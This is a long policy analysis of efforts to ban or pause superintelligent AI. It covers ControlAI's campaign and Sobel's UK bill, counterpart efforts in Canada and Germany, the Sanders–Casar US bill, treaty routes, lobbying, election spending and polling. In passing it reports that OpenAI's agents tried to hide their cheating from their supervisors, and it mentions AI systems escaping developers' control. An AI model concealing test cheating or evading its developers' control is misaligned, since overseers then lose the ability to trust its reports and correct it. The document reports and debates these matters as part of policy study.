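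On 18 March the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors from three parties proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, which ControlAI had helped to draft, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a situation reasonably likely to cause large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to national security or severe, widespread harm to human life. The minister would also have had to report on what could cause such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

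The amendment would have been a rare chance to get the campaign's ideas into law, because the government had set aside parliamentary time for the bill and wanted it to pass. But the bill reached the Lords without the shutdown power. Peers then proposed a similar "kill switch", which the government rejected. According to Mondaq (2026), the Cabinet Office told the BBC that Britain could not "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop anyone from developing or misusing a system elsewhere.

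That objection is right about a model running in Texas, but it is weaker for a runaway system using computers in Britain, which a minister could at least cut off. Either way, the power would not amount to a pause, because developers could keep training more capable models until an emergency began.

### Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced his Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. He told MPs that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Out-Law. The details below come from the campaign's published text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

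Under the draft, a system must be able to overcome the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police to count as superintelligent. The draft also controls three kinds of "precursor", so that officials could act before a system met that test.

| Precursor | What the draft covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power from AI chips | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and for what |
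| Skills | Breaking into computers, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against improving these skills |
| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out much of AI research themselves | Prohibited |

An individual who broke the central prohibitions could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally order the model destroyed. Companies that had taken the required precautions could report accidents without the same fear of prosecution, so incidents like July's might become known sooner.

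Inspectors could test a model and bar its developer from watching or recording the test, so that the developer could not train the model to pass. The prohibitions would also bind the government, so the draft, unlike the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention, has no general exemption for military projects.

The draft reaches further than Miotti suggests in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, which insists that a ban would not affect AI in general. Under the draft, deliberately making a model much better at breaking into computers on its own counts as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the developer intends the model for defence. The ban on automated research could also affect leading companies soon. According to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter of 29 November that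 companies were already using AI to build their next models. The draft would still allow AI assistance if a person approved the objectives and methods before each important stage.

MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit on computing operations that inspectors can check, while this bill leaves any numerical limits to later regulations. Ministers could adapt those limits as the technology changed, but developers could not tell from the bill how large a training run they could lawfully start. The text also needs editing, because the penalty for neglecting the required precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence.

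### The duty to seek a treaty

The draft would oblige the home secretary to seek an international agreement banning superintelligence worldwide. The agreement should include inspections, a way for more states to join, and measures to induce them to join. The home secretary would have to convene ministers from different countries at least twice a year and consult the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). An annual report to Parliament would describe the progress of negotiations, and the first would have to set out the government's aims.

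This is a duty to try to reach an agreement, because no British law can make the United States or China agree. A reluctant government could comply by holding meetings and reporting that they had failed. Ministers would still have to explain every year what they had tried, which they don't have to do now.

The British ban would begin three months after the bill became law, whether or not any other country had acted. A developer working wholly abroad would not commit an offence, but research in London for a model trained in America could be illegal if it formed a substantial part of the work. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could therefore avoid the ban by moving enough of its research overseas.

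A minimum participation clause could delay the prohibition until particular countries had passed similar laws, so Britain would still have something to offer in the negotiations. The case for acting first is that Britain would be asking others to accept a rule it already followed. But a British ban would give the British public little protection from a system built in California.

### The government's reply

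On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July. They asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, as Stan (2026) reports in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

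The government was planning other legislation. When peers asked about AI laws in July, the minister pointed to a bill to make regulation support economic growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs, called for a broad AI law and a single regulator, as LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI* reports. Such a law would be closer to the European Union's approach than to a ban.

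By 30 November Burnham was using language much closer to the campaign's. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI which improved itself without human involvement would be a dangerous tipping point. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims: people should be able to control AI and intervene, developers should disclose risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public without reaching "bad actors". None of these aims bans a type of AI system or limits training. Burnham hopes to have the compact signed at a summit in November 2027, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

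Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that week that he was "incredibly worried" about the risk of extinction, but he concluded that Britain should build more AI itself, shaped by its own values (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*). ControlAI's strategy assumes that people who understand the danger will support prevention, but Narayan's response suggests that fear of extinction can also be a reason to join the AI race.

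How much ControlAI contributed to Burnham's change of tone is unclear. The AI Security Institute had just written to him, a cyberattack apparently carried out with AI had disrupted the welfare ministry, and the Hugging Face incident had happened in the month he took office. Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham at the hearing, says a report his committee published two weeks earlier set out many of the same principles.

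### Where the bill stands

Sobel used the ten minute rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech proposing a new law. Such bills rarely pass. MPs consider them on a few Fridays each year, after bills that won priority in a ballot. If there is no time left for debate, a single MP can stop a bill by calling out "Object". On 4 July 2025 MPs blocked a series of bills this way, including proposals on car park safety and animal shelters, and each received a new date, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

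The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November. It probably did not take place that day, because *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Ben Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, had secured that debate to call for binding rules and international cooperation. A debate of this kind cannot compel the government to act.

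By early December Sobel's bill had not become law, and Downing Street's new AI programme did not include it. If the bill does not pass before the parliamentary session ends, it will lapse and a supporter will have to reintroduce it.

### Who gets to see ministers

AI companies mostly lobby ministers rather than backbench MPs. The Torchbearer assessment found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the industry on AI in official records from October 2024 to December 2025. The technology department held 314 of them, and industry participants there outnumbered those from outside the industry by 8.7 to 1. Google and DeepMind alone had 37 meetings, compared with 28 for all non-industry participants combined. ControlAI had about one ministerial meeting, and none at the technology department.

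These counts cannot be compared directly with ControlAI's 160 meetings. The industry figure counts only ministers' meetings with more than 50 organisations, while ControlAI is one group that mainly met backbench MPs and peers. MPs do not have to publish their meetings, so nobody knows how often companies met them. The records also omit informal contacts and conversations with ministers' political advisers. The meetings are evidence that companies had access to ministers, but not that they lobbied against a ban. The companies may have discussed investment or government contracts, and all the meetings took place before Sobel introduced his bill.

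Meetings with ministers are still more useful in Britain than a similar number with backbenchers, because the government controls most of the Commons timetable and can usually stop a private member's bill by denying it time. The imbalance continued in 2026, when Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday before his November hearing. Sobel's bill would give the main powers to the home secretary, whose department deals with security and has less reason than the technology department to promote the industry.

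### When signatures became law

The campaign for the Climate Change Act of 2008 is the closest precedent for what ControlAI is attempting. Friends of the Earth launched the "Big Ask" in May 2005, when no country had a binding national climate law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, or roughly 310 per seat, and 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, signed a motion calling for a climate bill. Such motions lapse when a session ends, so the campaign collected these signatures in about 18 months.

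The Torchbearer assessment ranks ControlAI at or near the top for speed among the campaigns it studied. But that ranking uses a total that includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, and ControlAI's lead disappears if only MPs are counted.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Period | MPs per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 months | 35 | No law so far |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 | No law |
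| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | Referendum in 2016 |
| Big Ask | 412 | About 18 months | 275 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

The comparison is a little unfair to ControlAI, which began with no contacts and a subject that few MPs had considered. The People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman and a friendly press, and Friends of the Earth had far more staff. An MP also commits to less by signing a parliamentary motion than by supporting a particular law.

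The success of these campaigns depended on more than the number of signatures. Nearly 200 MPs support Zero Hour, but no government has adopted its bill. The Big Ask also benefited from competition between the parties. David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, backed a climate bill in September 2006, and Tony Blair's Labour government announced its own two months later. Ministers then wrote the bill and gave it parliamentary time, and only a handful of MPs opposed it at the end.

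About 7% of MPs back ControlAI's call for a ban, but no major party leader does. If the campaign wins a law, it will probably be in the same way, with the government adopting a version of the idea because the opposition might do so first. That version could be weaker, and Burnham's guardrails may be an early example. A ban also depends on the countries that lead in AI, whereas Britain could cut its emissions on its own.

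### What elections do to a caucus

A group of supporters can shrink quickly if they all belong to one party. The Conservative Environment Network, founded by Conservative insiders, took about 15 years to grow to more than 130 MPs, around 37% of the party's members in the Commons, but had 49 after the 2024 election.

The network shrank because voters had removed so many Conservatives, not because the remaining ones had lost interest. The party had won only 121 seats, and the network still included about 40% of its MPs.

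ControlAI's campaign could survive a change of government more easily because its signatories come from several parties, including both main ones. This matters for a treaty that has to last for decades. But signatories also leave Parliament. More than half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to the Commons, so a campaign that needs ten years would have to replace many of its supporters.

### Canada and Germany

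ControlAI has taken the same method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. If all of them sat in the federal parliament, they would make up more than a fifth of its members. The meetings led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence, where Miotti testified, as did Malo Bourgon of MIRI, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. Hearings can do more than a petition, because a Canadian committee can require the government to respond to its report.

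In June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligence, a stronger demand than the one in the British statement. A Canadian MP has an advantage over Sobel because members' bills come up in an order decided by lottery, and a bill that reaches its turn normally gets two hours of debate and a vote. The government can still defeat the bill, but its supporters would learn how many MPs were willing to vote for it.

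The German campaign also began with one staff member. According to Andrea, the combined number of lawmakers briefed in Canada and Germany rose from about 50 to more than 100 between January and March 2026. In September Miotti called Sobel's bill the first of its kind in the world, so neither Canada nor Germany had a similar bill by then.

The British approach is harder to copy in Germany. To introduce a bill, a member of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, needs the support of a parliamentary group or 5% of all members, currently 32 people. A national ban might also conflict with the EU's AI Act, which is meant to stop member states from adding their own restrictions on developing or selling AI unless the Act allows them. German legislators may therefore achieve more by pressing their government to seek an EU-wide ban, because Germany's large population gives it considerable weight in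 votes between governments.

### Is this coordination between countries?

The press has begun to treat these efforts as a single movement. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) covered Sobel's bill together with the one Senator Sanders was preparing in Washington. But the two bills define superintelligence differently, so a company could comply with one and break the other.

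A campaign with a common message can prepare several countries for an agreement even if their legislators never speak to each other. In Putnam's terms, it widens each country's win-set, the range of international agreements that could win approval at home. It also lets supporters in Ottawa point to a bill in London when opponents say that nobody else is considering a ban.

Coordination requires more, because each side has to adjust to what the others do. Legislators could agree on a definition, put the same questions to their ministers in the same week, or write bills that take effect only when the others pass. So far, they are connected mostly through ControlAI. If it lost its funding or changed its strategy, legislators who had dealt only with its staff might have no reason to stay in touch with each other. A standing cross-national caucus would be more durable, and the Inter-Parliamentary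 Union, an organisation of national parliaments, already gives legislators somewhere to meet.

Governments negotiate treaties, so even a well-organised caucus would have most influence after the negotiations, and how much would depend on the country. The Bundestag must pass a law to approve important treaties. The British House of Commons can block ratification for as long as it keeps voting against it. The Canadian government can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote, although it needs Parliament to pass any changes to domestic law. A legislator's signature therefore matters more in Germany, where the legislator could later vote on the treaty itself, than in Canada.

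## Lobbying over a pause in the United States

Most of the leading AI companies are American, so British, Canadian or German laws would have little effect on them. Congress could stop them on its own, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to do so. Several AI companies offered to slow down voluntarily, President Trump rejected limits, and two rival groups of donors spent more than $110 million on that year's congressional elections.

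### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers systems that beat humans in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This definition is narrower than the one in the sponsors' summary of 3 September, which covered systems able to match humans across a broad range of tasks, so a model that only matches people at many kinds of office work would no longer count.

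The bill would also freeze work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. The freeze would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. That could take years. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. A president could prolong the freeze by leaving posts empty or shorten it by filling them quickly.

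After the freeze, a company would need a federal charter to build advanced AI, and regulators could examine its models, visit its sites and question its employees, as Scripps News explains. The company would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. Certain company decision-makers, and individuals outside companies, could face up to 20 years in prison if they recklessly broke the law. A company could lose its charter and forfeit its technology.

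Casar says the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. He told reporters that nobody was coming to take away their ChatGPT. But Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that in July OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors. A strict regulator could treat that as deceiving humans, so the ban on precursors might affect existing types of model.

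The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work on this with the State Department. According to MeriTalk, Casar wants the pause to accompany an "enforceable and verifiable treaty with China", but the pause would begin before any negotiations and could end without a treaty.

In early November the bill was still in committee (Tom's Guide, *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, 2026). It will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their chances will be better then, because Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026). Sanders and Casar had said that the bill should be a top Democratic priority if the party won (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill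 to Ban AI Superintelligence*). But Trump, whose term ends in January 2029, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, so the sponsors would need many Republican votes.

Two bipartisan bills propose weaker measures than a pause. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the government step in if a model posed a catastrophic risk. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House committee responsible for such bills, said in September that a bipartisan law might not pass until 2027.

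### How the United States would approve a treaty

The president can ratify a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting agree to it. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The House does not vote on treaties, but both chambers would have to pass a law before the government could prosecute American developers for breaking a treaty's limits.

The Senate has approved some of the treaties that advocates of a pause cite as models. It approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to 0 in 1988 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, and the United States has never ratified it.

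Most international agreements the United States makes are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The president can submit an executive agreement to both chambers of Congress for approval by simple majority or, within limits, conclude it alone.

| Route | Who approves it | Example | Use for a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of senators voting | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Could require a halt, with a law to enforce it at home |
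| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in each chamber | Interim agreement on missiles with the Soviet Union, 1972 | Much the same as a treaty |
| Agreement by the president alone | The president | Paris Agreement on climate, 2016 | Could use only powers the president already has |
| Political commitment | The president | Understanding with China on military AI, 2026 | Creates no legal duty |

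The most useful precedent is the 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers on both sides for five years while the two governments negotiated something more permanent. Congress approved it by joint resolution, which needs a simple majority in each chamber, whereas a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A pause on AI could take the same form, and the lower threshold could decide whether it is approved. In 1993 the Senate approved the law carrying out the North American Free Trade Agreement by 61 votes to 38, too few for a treaty.

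A president could not safely impose a pause without Congress. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any agreement that obliges the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an armament, but the armed forces' growing use of AI would give opponents of a pause a good case that it does. A president also needs legal authority over private companies. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. That suggests a president could promise China advance notice of large training runs, but halting them would probably take a new law.

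A president can undo what an earlier president did alone. Barack Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement, Trump took it out, Biden rejoined and Trump left again. Biden's reporting rule lasted fifteen months, until Trump cancelled the order behind it on his first day back in office. Even Senate approval doesn't make a treaty permanent. In 2019 Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without asking the Senate.

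Requiring only simple majorities would widen the range of deals the United States could approve, which Putnam calls its win-set. It would also make a deal look less secure to Beijing, because a narrow majority is easier to lose.

### Companies that offer to slow down

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that spending more on preventing harm was no longer enough. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he argued, as NDTV (2026) reports. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would then cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

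The first step provides information. An evaluator working inside Anthropic could discover a dangerous training run, and tell the public if the terms of access allowed, but could not stop the run. The second step would slow development, but American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. The companies might therefore need the government's permission to coordinate. If so, an administration that opposes slowing down could easily prevent it by refusing.

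Leading executives had already said they would slow down if others did. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. In February Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" on similar terms, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. A verified treaty would meet their condition, but a purely American pause would not. Casar told Roll Call that some in the industry had objected to a compulsory pause at home without an international agreement. These positions are consistent, but they require nothing of the companies until governments negotiate a treaty.

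Earlier promises give some reason for doubt. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders points out that Meta once said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology became too dangerous to operate safely. Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023 but weakened it in February 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

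Some employees of AI companies go further than their employers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill. Scholz said the most likely result of the current course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). They know the work closely and risk their careers by speaking out, but a few endorsements from companies with thousands of staff don't show what most employees think.

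Campaigners for AI safety also disagree with each other. The Alliance for Secure AI wants an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, but its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman with a senior role on the House committee on China, wants an agreement with Beijing on inspections and safety standards, which also falls short of a pause.

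### The White House Accord

In September, Trump dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as a "HOAX". He argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that more regulation would help China. His administration prefers voluntary arrangements. In June he signed an order that lets developers choose whether to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

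On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

Everything in the accord is therefore voluntary, including whether to act on an auditor's warning. Some signatories had just asked for a slower pace and others wanted to keep going at full speed, so the terms had to be acceptable to both. Auditors could still help with a later treaty, because they would gain experience of examining AI companies from the inside. But the accord makes a law less likely in the short run, since companies and the White House can both say they have already dealt with the problem.

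### Would a pause give China the lead?

Guthrie said it would be "extremely naive and extremely dangerous" to limit American AI and expect China to follow out of altruism. Casar argued that pausing the most advanced American work would slow China as well, because "Chinese models currently get trained on American models."

American agencies have accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and others of distillation, which is some evidence that these companies save time and money by copying. Even if the accusations are right, they don't show how fast the companies would progress without anything new to copy.

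Whether the United States would keep its lead and whether dangerous systems would arrive later are separate questions, as a simple example shows. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. Suppose that both countries now advance at the same speed and that the United States freezes development for two years. The last column shows how far the world's most advanced model has come, in months of progress at today's speed, counting from China's starting point.

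| Chinese speed during an American freeze | China catches up after | Position after 24 months | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6 months | China leads by 18 months | 24 |
| Half | 12 months | China leads by 6 months | 12 |
| A quarter | 24 months | Level | 6 |
| No freeze | Never | United States leads by 6 months | 30 |

The freeze would protect the American lead for two years only if it slowed China's AI progress by three quarters, which seems unlikely. If it halved China's speed, the United States would fall behind, but the world's best model would be far less advanced than without a freeze. Casar's argument therefore gives stronger support for a freeze as a way to reduce danger than as a way to preserve the American lead.

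The table's figures are probably too favorable to his argument. American companies would go on selling their existing models during a freeze, so Chinese developers could keep copying them until they caught up. If China advanced at full speed for the first six months and at half speed for the other eighteen, it would finish nine months ahead. Chip shortages might slow China more than the lack of models to copy, which is one reason the bill includes export controls.

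Guthrie's objection is strong against a long American freeze with no prospect of a treaty, but it doesn't address Casar's wider proposal to use the pause to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. China would have less reason to offer anything in return for a halt that the United States had already begun, although the threat to resume would give it some. Congress could avoid this by delaying the freeze until China had accepted matching limits, just as the Montreal Protocol took effect only once the main consumers of CFCs had ratified it, but American development would continue in the meantime.

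### The super PACs and their donors

Most of the election money came through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest on the industry's side is Leading the Future, backed mainly by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It started with more than $100 million and supports a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws.

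Public First wants tighter regulation but is not campaigning for a pause. It is partly funded by Anthropic, which announced a $20 million gift in February 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
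| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Result of that primary | Bores lost | Bores lost |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, ran in June for the Democratic nomination in a Manhattan district. Public First spent almost twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. Leading the Future concentrated on such primaries, where fewer people vote and candidates are less well known. It spent $27.38 million on them in all, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

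Its largest general election effort failed when Darline Graham, a Republican senator whom Trump had chosen to run in South Carolina, lost a state that he had carried by 18 points in 2024. Press reports give different totals for the money behind her because they count different committees. American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent more than $2 million. Including Building the Future, a new committee closely linked to the network, brings the total to $4.8 million. American Mission also backed Republicans in close House races in Montana and North Carolina, and both lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost.

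Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had each written a major state law on AI, won seats in the House with help from Public First. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, who lost.

Some donors had become uneasy before the vote. In September, Brockman backed out of donating another $25 million, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the AI committees were changing their tactics amid opposition from both parties.

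Meta has put most of its political money into state elections. Early in 2026 it planned to spend about $65 million on state candidates friendly to the industry, through several committees including the American Technology Excellence Project. State legislators do not vote on treaties or federal bans, so this money matters mainly for state regulation.

### What the election results can show

Leading the Future's record of 41 winners is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost seven of eight close races would have the same record.

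Close races are more informative, but the best-known count combines crypto and AI spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) examined twelve competitive races in which crypto or AI committees had spent money. The committees' side lost nine of them, and they spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, crypto companies alone spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and Brown won. That race probably accounts for most of the $74.7 million, and its donors were mainly concerned with crypto regulation.

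The national swing to the Democrats is a larger problem for the claim that these Republicans lost because they supported AI companies. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. If the claim were true, Republicans who favoured regulation should have done better, but several whom Public First had supported through an affiliated committee also lost.

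Opposition to data centres helped some Democrats. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both campaigned on voters' unease about them. But people object to data centres because of electricity bills, water use and noise as well as the risks of AI, so a voter who opposes one nearby may have no view on a treaty with China.

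The Bores race is the clearest test of the spending's effect, because all the candidates were Democrats and the national swing could not affect the result. Bores, the best-known advocate of regulation, lost despite the large sum spent in favour of it. It is unclear whether the $8 million spent against him caused his defeat, since primary voters had other reasons to choose between the candidates.

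Money can also influence legislators in a way that election results don't show. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, says Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" legislators into avoiding AI safety altogether. If a senator drops a bill to avoid an expensive campaign against him, Leading the Future may never spend money in his state. The threat looks weaker since November, when the general election candidate the group spent the most to support lost. The group has said it will keep spending in the 2028 campaign.

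The clearest consequence is that committees of Congress have new Democratic chairs. They can call executives to testify under oath, as Casar has demanded, and issue subpoenas, of which Senator Ed Markey has promised a great many. Neither step requires Trump's signature. An investigation could establish how often AI systems have escaped their developers' control. Neither the government nor an American inspector can currently demand that information in full.

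### Lobbying disclosures

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies must report their spending every quarter. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that includes lobbying on privacy, competition and many other subjects.

Lobbying disclosure reports list bills and topics, but not which side a company took or how much it spent on each topic, so nobody can calculate from them what the industry spends on opposing a pause. Meetings between a chief executive and the president usually don't appear in them either, because an executive who spends little of his time lobbying does not have to register. Jensen Huang's approaches to Trump over chip sales to China, probably the most effective lobbying of recent years on AI exports, would be hard to find in the reports.

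### What polls ask about a pause

In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good. In another exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. Neither question was about a pause, and answers to the second don't show whether voters feared superintelligence or were annoyed by data centre construction.

Polls closer to the subject give different results depending on the wording. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, published a survey of 2,000 American adults. In it, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept superintelligence after enough testing, and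 these two groups would disagree about the Sanders–Casar bill.

In 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a six-month pause, the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran a survey about pausing certain kinds of AI development. About 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it, a smaller majority than in the survey two years later. Opinion may have changed between the two surveys, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole gap.

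In 2025 Gallup asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Slower development is a mild drawback, though. None of these polls measured support for an American pause if China carried on, or for a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Opponents would raise both issues during a fight over ratification, and support would probably fall.

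### The alliance against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement therefore calls for a pause with demanding conditions, whereas Sanders and Casar propose a permanent ban. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

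*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed in March and added membership organisations. Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association have endorsed it, as have the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the left-wing Progressive Democrats of America. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign for much stricter limits, also support it.

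A senator who ignores AI researchers may listen to teachers or churches in his state, so an alliance like this could matter in a vote that needs 67 senators. But its members joined for different reasons. SAG-AFTRA went on strike for 118 days in 2023, partly to stop studios from replacing actors with digital copies. A good labour law might satisfy the union without limiting AI training. The Alliance for Secure AI also endorsed the declaration but then declined to support the Sanders–Casar ban.

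The alliance has brought together politicians who agree on little else. A week before introducing the bill, Sanders attended a conference on AI with Republicans including Bannon. Both men also oppose new data centres. In March Sanders had introduced a bill to halt their construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This earlier bill would slow training by limiting new computing power, but companies could keep using their existing data centres. It went to a committee, as did the later ban.

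No federal law has come from this so far. Opponents of the industry have had more success defending existing laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, after protests from child-safety groups, unions and state officials of both parties. That December Congress left a similar measure out of the annual defence bill, and Trump issued an executive order against the state laws instead. In both cases the alliance's side only had to stop Congress from acting. Ratifying a treaty would take the votes of 67 senators, so the industry could block one with 34.

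## International parliamentary assemblies and the United Nations

Legislators who want an international agreement on AI can already meet through several permanent organisations. The largest, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), has 183 national parliaments as members, according to the IPU's *Global legislators call for AI guardrails* (2025). The IPU gives them shared texts, technical advice and a place to meet. The United Nations offers governments a similar forum. Of these bodies, only the UN Security Council can compel a state to restrict AI, and the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions.

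Technical advice may be the most practical of these services. A legislator voting on a training threshold needs an independent expert to explain what a model trained with that much computation can do. Legislators in Geneva in July 2026 reported that many parliaments, particularly in developing countries, have no such expert (Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, *Geneva AI Week reinforces the essential role of Parliaments*, 2026).

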